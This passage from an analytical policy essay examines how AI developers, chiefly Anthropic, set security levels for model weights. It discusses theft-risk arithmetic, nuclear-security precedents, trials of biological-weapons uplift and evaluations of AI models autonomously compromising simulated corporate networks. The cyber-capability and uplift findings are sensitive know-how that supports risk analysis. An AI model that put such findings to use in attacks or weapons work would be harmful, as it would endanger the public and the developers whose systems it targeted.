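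Each premise constrains part of the formula. If capable actors gain little, *o* is close to zero for states. If the thief is the only user, *t* is zero for every actor. If weapons are the only capability that matters, *o* and *t* can exclude all other harms. If the actors who gain are bad at stealing weights, *p* is small wherever *o* is large.

In an example with invented numbers, criminals have a 1 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year and would cause 100 units of extra harm with them. A leading cyber state has a 30 percent chance and would cause no extra harm. This leaves aside, for now, the possibility that either passes the weights on.

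- Criminals: 0.01 × 100 = 1.0
- State: 0.30 × 0 = 0

The matching rule gives a sensible result here, because all the risk comes from the criminals and a measure that stopped only the state would not reduce it.

But suppose the state's own use adds 3.3 units of harm instead of none. The risk from the state is then 0.30 × 3.3, or about 1.0, the same as the risk from the criminals. The state is thirty times as likely to get the model, which offsets the thirty times greater harm the model adds in the criminals' hands.

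The risk from an actor depends on its gain multiplied by the chance that it steals the model. In the sentence that excluded states, "meaningfully" applies only to the size of the gain, and most people who saw a gain of 3.3 next to a gain of 100 would say that the state doesn't gain meaningfully. Because a skilled thief is more likely to succeed than a clumsy one, a gain that a developer could safely ignore for the clumsy thief may be too large to ignore for the skilled one.

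Leaving an attacker out of scope makes this worse. The state in the example succeeds 30 percent of the time partly because the developer chose not to defend against it, so the state's gain has to be even closer to zero for the exclusion to be safe.

A defender of the rule could reply that the true figure for a state is far below 3.3. That may be true, and the invented numbers can't show whether it is. But checking it would require a more precise measurement than Anthropic's wording suggests, because someone would have to distinguish a gain of zero from a gain of three on a scale where the criminals gain a hundred. Anthropic's tests of its models were too imprecise even to show clearly whether a model was past the lower threshold.

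Anthropic referred to a state's *ability* to do harm, but *o* is the expected harm, which also depends on whether the state would use the weapon. A government might learn a great deal from a model but never act on it for fear of retaliation. In that case *o* would be small for a reason that no laboratory trial could detect. The same trial might find that a fanatical group gained only a little, although the group would use everything it learned.

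A developer deciding whether to move up a tier needs to know how far the higher tier would lower *p*. Suppose (again, the figures are invented) that stronger security would cut the state's chance of stealing the weights from 30 to 5 percent and the criminals' from 1 to 0.1 percent. If the state adds 3.3 units of harm, the upgrade removes about 0.8 units of risk from the state and 0.9 from the criminals. If the state adds no harm, the upgrade still removes the 0.9, because many of the measures that slow down a spy agency also slow down a gang. Stronger security therefore has some value even if all four premises are true, and the matching rule is a judgment that this value is too small to justify the cost.

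### The case for the rule

The best argument for the rule is the burden that security imposes. When Anthropic introduced its 2025 policy, it said that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". "Proportional" meant that safeguards should fit the nature and extent of a model's risks. The company could then concentrate its strictest protections on the models that pose the greatest risk, leave more flexibility for the others, and avoid slowing progress unnecessarily.

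Strict security slows research because each of RAND's higher levels restricts access to the weights further. It also slows safety researchers, since anyone studying a model's internals needs the weights or something close to them. If the extra security prevents only thefts that would have harmed nobody, the company has delayed this work for no benefit.

Security staff are scarce too. An engineer who spends a year on defences against a foreign intelligence service can't spend that year closing the holes that criminals use. In the earlier example where the state adds no harm, if moving engineers to the state problem raised the criminals' chance of success from 1 to 1.5 percent, the yearly risk would rise by half a unit, with no reduction elsewhere to offset it.

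Anthropic's hope that other companies would adopt similar frameworks also supports the rule, because they are less likely to copy a standard that is slow and very expensive to meet. If several developers have comparable models, a thief can take the least protected one, so extra security at the most careful company does little except change which company is robbed. A moderate standard that every leading developer meets could protect the public better than a high standard at one of them.

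An iterative approach works less well for theft than for other risks. Anthropic planned to measure its models regularly and adjust the safeguards as it learned. The company can tighten its classifiers for everyone if a new test shows that a model gives customers dangerous help, but if the test shows that the model helps states, it can't recover a copy that a state stole six months earlier. Anthropic left headroom in its tests in case somebody stole a model in the months after testing and improved it. But it considered only "widely accessible" improvements, meaning those available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. A leading state can build the infrastructure and may well have the information.

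These arguments are reasons to spend more where the risk is higher, but none of them favours the matching rule over every other proportional rule. A developer that estimated *p*, *o* and *t* for each attacker and spent accordingly would also be acting proportionally, and it might decide that keeping a state out was worth the money even though the state itself would gain very little. But the matching rule is simpler, because a developer can test for uplift but has no comparable test for how likely a theft is or where the weights would go afterwards.

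### Three other ways to choose a level

A developer could instead base its security on the worst harm that anyone could do with the weights, on their value to any thief, or on how much protection it can achieve. People sometimes defend the matching rule with arguments that support one of these alternatives. One example for comparing them is a model that would help beginners make a known weapon and would add nothing to a state's weapons programme, but that a foreign government wants for its own software industry.

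| Rule | What determines the level of security | Level for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Whom the model would meaningfully help to do harm | Enough to stop the non-state thieves it would help |
| Worst possible harm | The most damage that anyone could do with the weights | Enough to stop every thief from whom a dangerous user might get a copy, including the government |
| Value to any thief | How much anyone would spend or risk to get the weights | Enough to stop the government |
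| What is achievable | What the developer can build and afford | Whatever the developer can manage |

Setting security by the worst harm a model could do means a developer doesn't have to predict who will steal the weights or what they will do with them. This is attractive if the worst outcome is a pandemic. But the rule has no natural stopping point, because somebody can imagine a terrible use for almost any frontier model. A developer that followed it strictly might need more security than it could build, and have to stop training such models altogether. Some people would welcome that, but it is a much larger decision than setting a security budget.

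A model's value to a thief is a poor measure of the danger its theft poses to the public. A stolen model that saves a foreign company a hundred million dollars in training costs is a serious loss to the developer, but it doesn't kill anyone, and the developer already has a commercial reason to prevent it. But value helps to predict *p*. A government that would gain nothing for its weapons programme might still assign its best people to steal the model for economic reasons, and the matching rule does not account for this.

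A developer can meet a rule based on what is achievable, but the security level it sets depends on the developer's budget and skill, and could be far too low for a dangerous model. In 2025 Anthropic saw no conflict between this rule and the matching rule, since it believed that its required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic's own plans follow what it expects to achieve, while its recommendations for the industry still depend on whom a model would help. For models that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, for example, Anthropic recommends that a developer argue that no user, including one backed by a "top-tier" state, would become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by stealing the weights.

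### The comparison with nuclear material

Governments have long faced a similar problem with plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The main international guidance is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), usually called INFCIRC/225. It grades material by its usefulness for a nuclear explosive device and recommends stronger protection for the more useful grades. Each state then defines the attackers its facilities must be able to defeat, and regulators often write this description down as a "design basis threat".

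This approach separates how dangerous the material is from who might try to steal it, while the matching rule combines the two questions. A batch of plutonium keeps its grade even if the most likely thief already has plenty. The state, rather than the company that runs the plant, also chooses the adversary, whereas Anthropic chose the attackers for its own policy.

Weights also differ from plutonium physically, because anyone who passes them on can keep a copy. A thief who hands over two kilograms of plutonium no longer has it, and a government that recovers it has solved the problem. Onward transfer is therefore a bigger concern for weights, and a developer has less reason than a nuclear plant operator to consider only the first thief.

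American nuclear regulation offers a precedent for leaving foreign states out of the threats a company must guard against. Under a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), a company applying for a reactor licence need not provide measures specifically against attacks by an enemy of the country, "whether a foreign government or other person". According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), which advises the US Congress, people at the time feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida.

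However, this exemption makes sense even if a hostile government would gain a lot from wrecking a reactor, as long as the armed forces deal with foreign governments and the company deals with everyone else. Government agencies may help AI developers too, but a developer that leaves intelligence services out of scope can't assume that someone else is stopping those services. The nuclear rule also deals with attacks on the plant, which a country would notice immediately, whereas a developer might never find out that its weights had been stolen.

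The NRC has been more open about considering what defenders can achieve when it sets its design basis threat. It described the threat as the adversary features against which private security forces "should reasonably have to defend". When it revised the threat in 2003, it indicated that a plant's private guards could not reasonably be expected to defend against everything, such as airborne attacks. The US Department of Energy sets a separate threat for its own nuclear sites. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, US intelligence and security agencies had jointly assessed the most likely threats to sites with the most sensitive nuclear material. The NRC helped develop that assessment but believed it did not apply to commercial facilities, and limited its own threat to what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against.

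This led to a dispute about criteria that applies equally to "meaningfully". GAO (2006), in *Nuclear Power Plants*, criticised the commissioners for making key decisions about the threat without criteria for what a private force could reasonably defend against. It also found that the way the NRC collected comments on a draft created the appearance of industry influence. GAO recommended explicit criteria for deciding which features of an attack would make it the work of an enemy of the United States, or too much for private guards. After the NRC published a new rule in March 2007, GAO recorded the recommendation as implemented. The rule now covered attackers working in several teams and coming from several directions, as critics had wanted. But in a court brief against the NRC, the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that the abilities of a private force should not determine the threat at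 all.

Anthropic has never published a figure or test for how much help to a state counts as meaningful, apart from the CBRN-4 definition. The nuclear dispute suggests that words like "reasonable" and "meaningful" need written criteria and an outside body that can ask for them, especially when those who would pay for stronger protection help decide what the words mean.

The IAEA is now revising INFCIRC/225 for the first time in more than a decade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, argues in *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) that governments must now consider nuclear security risks from states as well as from non-state terrorists. NTI's argument is mostly about armed attacks and coercion against power plants, so it supports only a general caution about leaving states out and has little bearing on theft.

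Its evidence on insiders is more directly relevant. According to NTI, insiders took part in nearly every case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium, and investigators never identified the person. Belgium responded by expanding surveillance and the use of rules that require two or three people to be present. Anthropic also has a two-person rule, but it put employees with access to the weights out of scope. In the nuclear cases, the people who could get around several layers of protection at once were those with authorised access.

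## Whether states and expert teams gain less from a model

The argument for excluding states starts from the premise that capable actors gain little from a model because they already have the scientists and laboratories they need. Whether this is true depends on the kind of help. A government with a working weapons laboratory doesn't need a tutor in basic microbiology, but it might want a tool that does months of design work in two days. Researchers have tested how much models help beginners with some care, but their exercises with experts have been much smaller. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's own findings about experts no longer fit the premise well.

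### Why expertise could lower or raise the gain

On a familiar task, a trained chemist already knows most of what a model could explain, and a state can ask another chemist for the rest. The definition of uplift also puts a limit on how much a competent person can improve:

uplift ≤ 1 − P(success with the baseline tools alone)

A team that succeeds nine times in ten at making a known agent can gain at most ten percentage points, however good the model is. But if the same team tries to design something nobody has made before, it might succeed one time in twenty, which raises the limit to 95 points. The limit therefore supports the premise only for tasks that capable actors have already mastered.

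A model can also speed up a programme in ways that a success rate does not show. Cutting a programme from ten years to four may let it finish before it loses its funding or is discovered. Even a good team lacks some specialists, and most governments would have trouble hiring one of the few world-leading experts who matter for novel weapons.

Experts need a model's help less, but they can use it more easily because they can tell which of its answers are wrong. Evidence is needed to show which effect is larger.

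### What beginners gained

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial with beginners. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks, the volunteers had to teach themselves five laboratory tasks that together imitate building a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers. The people who judged the results did not know which volunteers had access to the models.

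Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent, though this fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to a more than doubled success rate.

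The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warn against using their results as a worst case for newer models.

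The matching rule depends on beginners gaining a lot and experts gaining little. Hong and colleagues did not test experts, but their explanation of the result suggests that experts might have gained more. Trained people can question a model precisely and notice wrong answers that a beginner may miss. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, and people with AI asked for the correct materials no more often than people without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Prior biology experience did not detectably change how much people benefited from AI in the cell task, but nearly everyone was a beginner, so this is weak evidence about professionals.

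The same modest relative gain can also add more percentage points for actors who already succeed more often. For the three core tasks together, the researchers' best estimate was a 1.32-fold increase. That would raise a success rate of 6.6 percent by about two percentage points. If the same ratio held for a team that succeeds half the time unaided, it would add 16 points. Nobody has shown that the ratio carries over to such teams, but a small effect in beginners is not evidence that the effect in experts is even smaller.

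Beginners seem to gain more than states and expert teams when the task is to write a plan. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the document that describes the model and its tests, includes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores can't show how many would have failed in the lab.

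### What experts gained

The evidence on experts comes mostly from Anthropic's own tests. In May 2025, the company concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. Its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included expert panels, a trial in virology protocols, another in planning catastrophic attacks, and automated tests. It used a broader set for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The table lists the main exercises from the Mythos 5 system card.

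| Exercise | Who used the model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a biological attack | Five teams, each with a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and a skilled AI user | No group without the model reported | Moderate to high uplift at most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Planning with a novel chemical agent | Seven chemists with doctorates | Three chemists with only the internet | Mostly moderate uplift, significantly ahead of the internet group |
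| Protecting crops from an engineered fungus | Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI expert | Three specialist pairs against three generalist pairs, all with the model | Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs |
| Designing RNA sequences | The model alone, eight attempts | 57 people from the top of the US job market | Above the 90th percentile at prediction; one attempt beat the best human design |

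The chemistry results bear most directly on the premise that states and expert teams gain less from a model, and they suggest the opposite. Anthropic concluded that the model performed at the level of the user's own scientific expertise, so people with more expertise, and more skill at getting answers from it, gained more. The trial had only ten chemists, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with Hong and colleagues' explanation of why their beginners had difficulty.

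Anthropic called the crop exercise the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might cross CB-2. The pairs worked for 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the same output would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Every pair had the model, so the time saving rests on that estimate, and comparing the pairs shows only that specialist knowledge mattered little when everyone had the model. There were also only six pairs, and if luck alone had ranked them, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five.

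The biological defence specialists who red-teamed the model, probing it for weaknesses and dangerous abilities, were the nearest stand-ins for a state's own weapons scientists. According to Anthropic, these specialists regularly called it a "force-multiplier" that let experts work faster and cover more ground. Several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. They also found serious faults. The model preferred complicated designs to simple ones that were more likely to work, gave overconfident plans, and sometimes carried out a flawed request after noticing the flaw. It rarely suggested anything the reviewers considered new. These faults make the model less helpful to everyone, but an expert can catch more of them than a beginner can.

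Known cases of misuse can't yet fill the gaps in this evidence. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. The only case involving Mythos-class models was an attempt to copy a model through its answers. Monitoring customers would also miss anyone running stolen weights.

### How Mythos 5 could help experts without crossing CB-2

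Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but it placed the model near the border and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also wrote that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

Both statements can be true because they rest on different comparisons. The finding about expert teams compares a team that has the model with the same team without it, while CB-2 compares the model with a world-leading specialist. Suppose a team has a 10 percent chance of success alone, 25 percent with the model, and 50 percent with the specialist (these figures are invented). The model more than doubles the team's chances but is still a poor replacement for the specialist, so it has not crossed CB-2.

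Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, but the CB-2 threshold covers the whole process. The company ruled CB-2 out mainly because the model's ideas were weak and its strategic judgment was poor. It also noted that models tend to do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best science out of one still takes a lot of scientific and AI expertise. That last reason is much less reassuring about states than about amateurs, because a state can supply both kinds of expertise.

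The wording of the threshold may have decided the ruling. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May, about two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 card. The February version required only significant help, and a material increase in an expert team's chances of success sounds very much like significant help. But the February version also set a higher bar for the damage a weapon could do, and Anthropic did not publish a ruling on Mythos 5 against that version, so the model might have fallen short of it too. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. Even with a threshold that was easier to cross, Anthropic would not have had to strengthen its security, because version 3.0 of its policy had already removed that obligation.

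The matching rule leads to a different result from the policy because it depends on whether the model would meaningfully help an actor, whatever threshold the model has crossed. A material increase in the chance of building a novel biological weapon is almost certainly meaningful. One could reply that the finding is about well-resourced teams in general, and that a leading state would gain less because it already employs the specialists. Anthropic did not rely on this reply. It warned that a determined, sophisticated state "could have a significant chance of accessing unsafeguarded Mythos 5 biological capabilities", for instance by stealing the weights. If such a state would gain meaningfully, the inclusive half of the rule requires the developer to protect the weights from it.

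Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security controls, which it had not designed to stop a state targeting the company. It said that it did not currently believe such states were prioritising stealing its model weights, that the risk of their getting access was no higher than for other models on the market, and that it was developing stronger protections. These may be good reasons to accept the risk, but they depend on what states are trying to steal and what else they could get, not on the premise that states gain little from a model. A state's priorities can change faster than a company can rebuild its security, and the comparison with other models helps only if those models would be about as useful to a weapons team. Anthropic rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

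Anthropic reacted more strongly on the deployment side. It wrote in its launch announcement that the biological research abilities of Mythos-class models "pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors". It put new biology classifiers on Fable 5, the version of the model for general use. When these detect a sensitive request, an older model answers it or the system refuses. Only vetted users can get the full biological abilities. The same finding about expert users led to new restrictions on customers but no higher security standard for the weights. This may be because classifiers are much quicker to add than defences against an intelligence service. However, someone who stole the weights would avoid the new restrictions.

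### Actors who fall between the thresholds

Neither CB-1 nor CB-2 measures how much a model helps experts who want to make a known agent, whether they are a government's chemists or four microbiologists with doctorates and no state backing. The microbiologists might gain a fair amount, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could give information about known weapons specific enough to save even experts substantial time. This gap may matter little, because the model would probably have ASL-3 protection anyway, which should stop four scientists with no particular hacking skill. The gap becomes a problem when an actor in the middle can also defeat ASL-3.

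A rich terrorist organisation might manage that by hiring hackers. It could also hire a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user, the kind of team Anthropic tested in the attack-planning trial. Those teams reported large gains in planning, but every plan still had a critical gap. Anthropic could not test the designs in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many of the gaps a patient organisation with its own laboratory could have found and closed.

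The premise that states gain less from a model is weakest for a state starting its first weapons programme. Such a state has no experienced weapons scientists, so it may gain about as much as a team of generalists, even if its intelligence service is good at theft. The old CBRN-4 threshold was written on the assumption that state programmes already had expert teams, so it overlooked this case. The premise is strongest for a state with a mature programme that wants to make agents it already knows how to make. The 2025 policy excluded both kinds of state if they targeted Anthropic specifically.

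If knowledge makes help both less necessary and easier to use, the biggest gains may go to people with intermediate knowledge, who can judge an answer they could not have produced themselves. The generalist biologists in the crop exercise fit this description. Six pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but if it is real, a developer that tests only whether a model helps beginners and whether it can replace the world's best specialists could miss the users the model helps most.

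### The burden of proof when tests are ambiguous

The case for excluding states rested on a negative test result, which is weak evidence if the test would probably have missed the effect. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a model does or doesn't meaningfully help experts. It runs a trial with a 36 percent chance of detecting the help if it exists and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If the trial finds nothing, the developer should lower its estimate from 50 percent to about 40 percent, which is too small a drop to justify excluding states.

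The 2025 policy dealt with this by putting the burden of proof on Anthropic. In the Mythos 5 card, the default differs between the two thresholds. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether the model crossed CB-1, so it treated the model as having crossed, and wrote that it would do so by default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It was also uncertain about CB-2, but ruled that the model had not crossed. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had trouble showing that a model "near the border" was below the threshold, although that policy's threshold, CBRN-4, was not quite the same as CB-2.

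More testing may not resolve the uncertainty in time. Anthropic pointed out in February 2026 that thorough laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues stopped work in August 2025, their results appeared six months later, and Mythos 5 followed in June. Anthropic has had similar trouble with its separate threshold for AI research. It wrote in early 2026 that confidently ruling out that a model had reached this threshold had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

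Later rulings have left the question about experts open. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considered the uplift limited for people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up those who already had the expertise. In its Risk Report of August 2026, according to an account carried by Webull, the company again did not say that its models could replace the scarce experts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that document, notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from novel weapons at "low" while admitting substantial uncertainty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the document also discusses an internal model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". A thief can steal an unreleased model too, so a ruling about a released one may understate the risk from theft.

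In September, Anthropic ruled that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2 either. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that crossing is unlikely on the public evidence but criticises how Anthropic reached its conclusion. The ruling relied heavily on the subjective judgments of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also think Anthropic may have underestimated the model in the RNA design task. The model got two hours of computing and a million tokens, which cost about $50, while the human competitors worked for two to three hours at an estimated $150 to $250 an hour. Cost is a rough way to compare people with software, but the criticism is sound because models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget, which a state could afford.

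The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had reported no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. For the same models, Anthropic did report that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had reached findings consistent with Anthropic's own in another risk area. The Mythos 5 tests partly answer the concern, because the consultancy Deloitte supplied red-teamers and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA designs. But Anthropic alone decided what the resulting evidence showed. Epoch AI's *Do the Biorisk Evaluations of AI Labs Actually Measure the Risk* argues that developers usually publish too little about tests other than standard question sets for outsiders to tell what a score means. The CB-2 rulings depend on expert trials, which are tests of this kind.

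A final criticism is that the difficulty of measurement biases rulings towards "not crossed". gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* makes this argument and proposes intermediate warning levels that would apply before anyone could prove that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's defenders can point out that it restricted Fable 5 without waiting for such proof, which is roughly what a warning level would have required. But an intermediate level for security would have to specify which attackers the developer must stop while it remains uncertain how much a model helps experts, and Anthropic's current policy has no such level.

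## Whether skill at theft goes with skill at weapons

Even if a model helped only beginners at building weapons, security built for ordinary criminals would be enough only if those beginners were also bad at breaking into companies. Anthropic's exclusion of states depended on this assumption. On this view, a developer can rank all actors by a single measure of skill, from amateurs to leading states, and protect the weights against everyone below a certain level.

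### Two ladders

Actors can be ranked in two different ways, by how close they are to making a weapon without a model's help and by how well they can break into a network. Anthropic's CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 thresholds described people on the first ranking, and RAND's attacker classes use the second.

The two ladders agree at the top and bottom because money, staff and a government's protection help with both theft and weapons. In between they have less reason to agree, since a microbiologist learns nothing about intrusion by growing viruses and a ransomware gang doesn't need a laboratory. Intrusion also takes little equipment and pays well, so criminals have a reason to get good at it, while biological weapons offer them no comparable income. We would therefore expect more private groups near the top of the theft ladder than the weapons ladder.

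The table gives a realistic type of actor for each combination.

| | Little ability to make a weapon | Some or great ability to make a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Little ability to break into networks | An extremist cell with one science graduate and no hackers | A state with a modest weapons programme and a small, inexperienced cyber unit |
| Great ability to break into networks | A criminal group that develops its own intrusion tools and has no biologists | A leading power with weapons scientists and a large intelligence service |

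Ranking actors on a single scale for skill at both theft and weapons works for the extremist cell and the leading power, but it misplaces the other two. The model would add a lot to what the criminal group could do in biology, and the group might also be able to steal it. Most such groups want money and have no use for a pathogen, so the expected harm from their own use may be small. Anthropic didn't make this argument about motive, and it doesn't cover a group that wants a pathogen and gets its hacking skill from somebody else.

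Even a strong correlation between the two skills wouldn't show that the lower tier of security is enough. If 99 of every 100 groups that a model would help are poor thieves, the lower tier stops those 99 but leaves the developer exposed to the last one, and the developer can't undo even one theft.

### Security set too low or too high

Suppose the rich sect with no biologists buys an advanced intrusion tool or borrows one from a friendly government. The matching rule requires the developer to keep the sect out, but it is unclear whether the ASL-3 standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) did. The standard covered terrorist organisations but excluded about ten private groups with state-level resources or backing that were "capable of developing novel attack chains". A sect that buys a finished attack has not developed one, so it seems to be covered. ASL-3 security would then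 have to stop the purchased attack, and defences that could do that would also stop many attacks by states.

If the hacking tool came from a government, the sect might count as having "backing" and so fall out of scope. But the tool wouldn't add to the sect's knowledge of biology, so the sect would gain as much from the model as before.

Security could also be set too high at CBRN-4, the threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes, which Anthropic expected to pair with ASL-4 security. States differ enormously in their ability to steal model weights. If the only state a model would help has competent chemists but hackers no better than a criminal syndicate's, security at about RAND's SL3 might keep it out, and SL4 would be more than the matching rule calls for. Anthropic's 2026 recommendations deal with this better because the level they recommend for novel weapons depends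 on the strongest plausible attackers.

A developer would be wrong to count on this saving, because "moderately resourced" described the weapons programme, not the country's intelligence service. A government that can pay for a weapons programme can probably also fund an attack in RAND's fourth class, and it can buy some of what its own hackers lack.

### What an attacker can buy

Brokers run an established trade in exploits, which are working ways to take advantage of a flaw, for zero-day flaws. They buy exploits from the people who discover them and sell them mostly to government agencies. Zerodium, one of the best-known brokers, used to publish its prices. In 2019 it offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by the owner. That is more than RAND's $1 million budget for an entire OC3 operation, but well within the budget for OC4. Exploits for less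 well-defended software cost much less.

Other companies sell a finished service. NSO Group, an Israeli firm, licenses its Pegasus spyware to governments, which use it to take over phones. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over the targeting of about 1,400 of its users, and a US judge found the company liable in December 2024. Taking over a phone may help an attacker get into a data centre. Anthropic has listed six routes by which an attacker might reach its weights, and the first is through employees' laptops and phones.

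This market helps states more than sects. NSO says it sells only to governments, so the obvious customer is a state with money and few hackers of its own. That weakens the argument that SL4 is excessive against such a state. A sect would have to find a less scrupulous seller. Criminal markets offer private buyers stolen passwords, rented ransomware and access to networks that others have already hacked, but ASL-3 was designed to stop most of these kinds of attack.

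A purchased exploit loses much of its value once the vendor fixes the flaw and customers install the fix, and it usually gets the buyer through only one layer of defence. The buyer still has to find the weights and move terabytes of data out before anyone notices. The premise therefore depends on how often private groups buy the best tools and hire people who can use them, and advertised prices are poor evidence of that.

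### How AI models perform in simulated attacks

AI could improve far more people's ability to steal model weights than the exploit market has. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked AI progress in skills relevant to both theft and weapons. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models had started to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience, whereas in 2023 they could complete only those suited to someone with less than a year. Models had also surpassed experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work.

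An attacker doesn't need one model that is good at both theft and weapons. It could break into a developer using a model it can already access, and steal a different model that is better at biology.

To test whether models can sustain a long attack, AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

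A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Epoch AI attributes some early disagreement about Mythos Preview to there being two versions, since the earlier one was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. A judgment about which attackers a security standard can stop may therefore go out of date even if no new model is released.

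AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The estimates are least certain for the longest tasks, because AISI had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more.

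These results don't show that a model could steal an AI company's weights. The simulated networks were small and contained weaknesses that AISI had put there. The models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and they faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. Stealing weights from a developer with ASL-3 security would involve all the difficulties that AISI left out.

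### Whether criminals can get these models

A model can help a criminal only if the criminal has access to it. The strongest models are usually closed, so their developers can cut a criminal off, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it unsupervised. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

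On short tasks, the strongest open model in that comparison, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. A full-length attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. But neither of these closed models was Mythos Preview, and AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

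Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out soon afterwards. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But it fully succeeded at none of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the best models in the comparison averaged 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work.

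In the summer of 2026, a private group could get capable and nearly unrestricted help with routine parts of an intrusion, but its free assistant was still poor at the hardest exploits. Skill at those exploits is close to the skill Anthropic had used to distinguish the ten groups it excluded.

### From Critical to Zero Energy

The closed models soon went further. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, has a cyber threshold called Critical. A model meets it if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies of attack against hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. In August 2026 it wrote that it could not rule out that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, met the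 Critical threshold, and in September it designated Astra as Critical.

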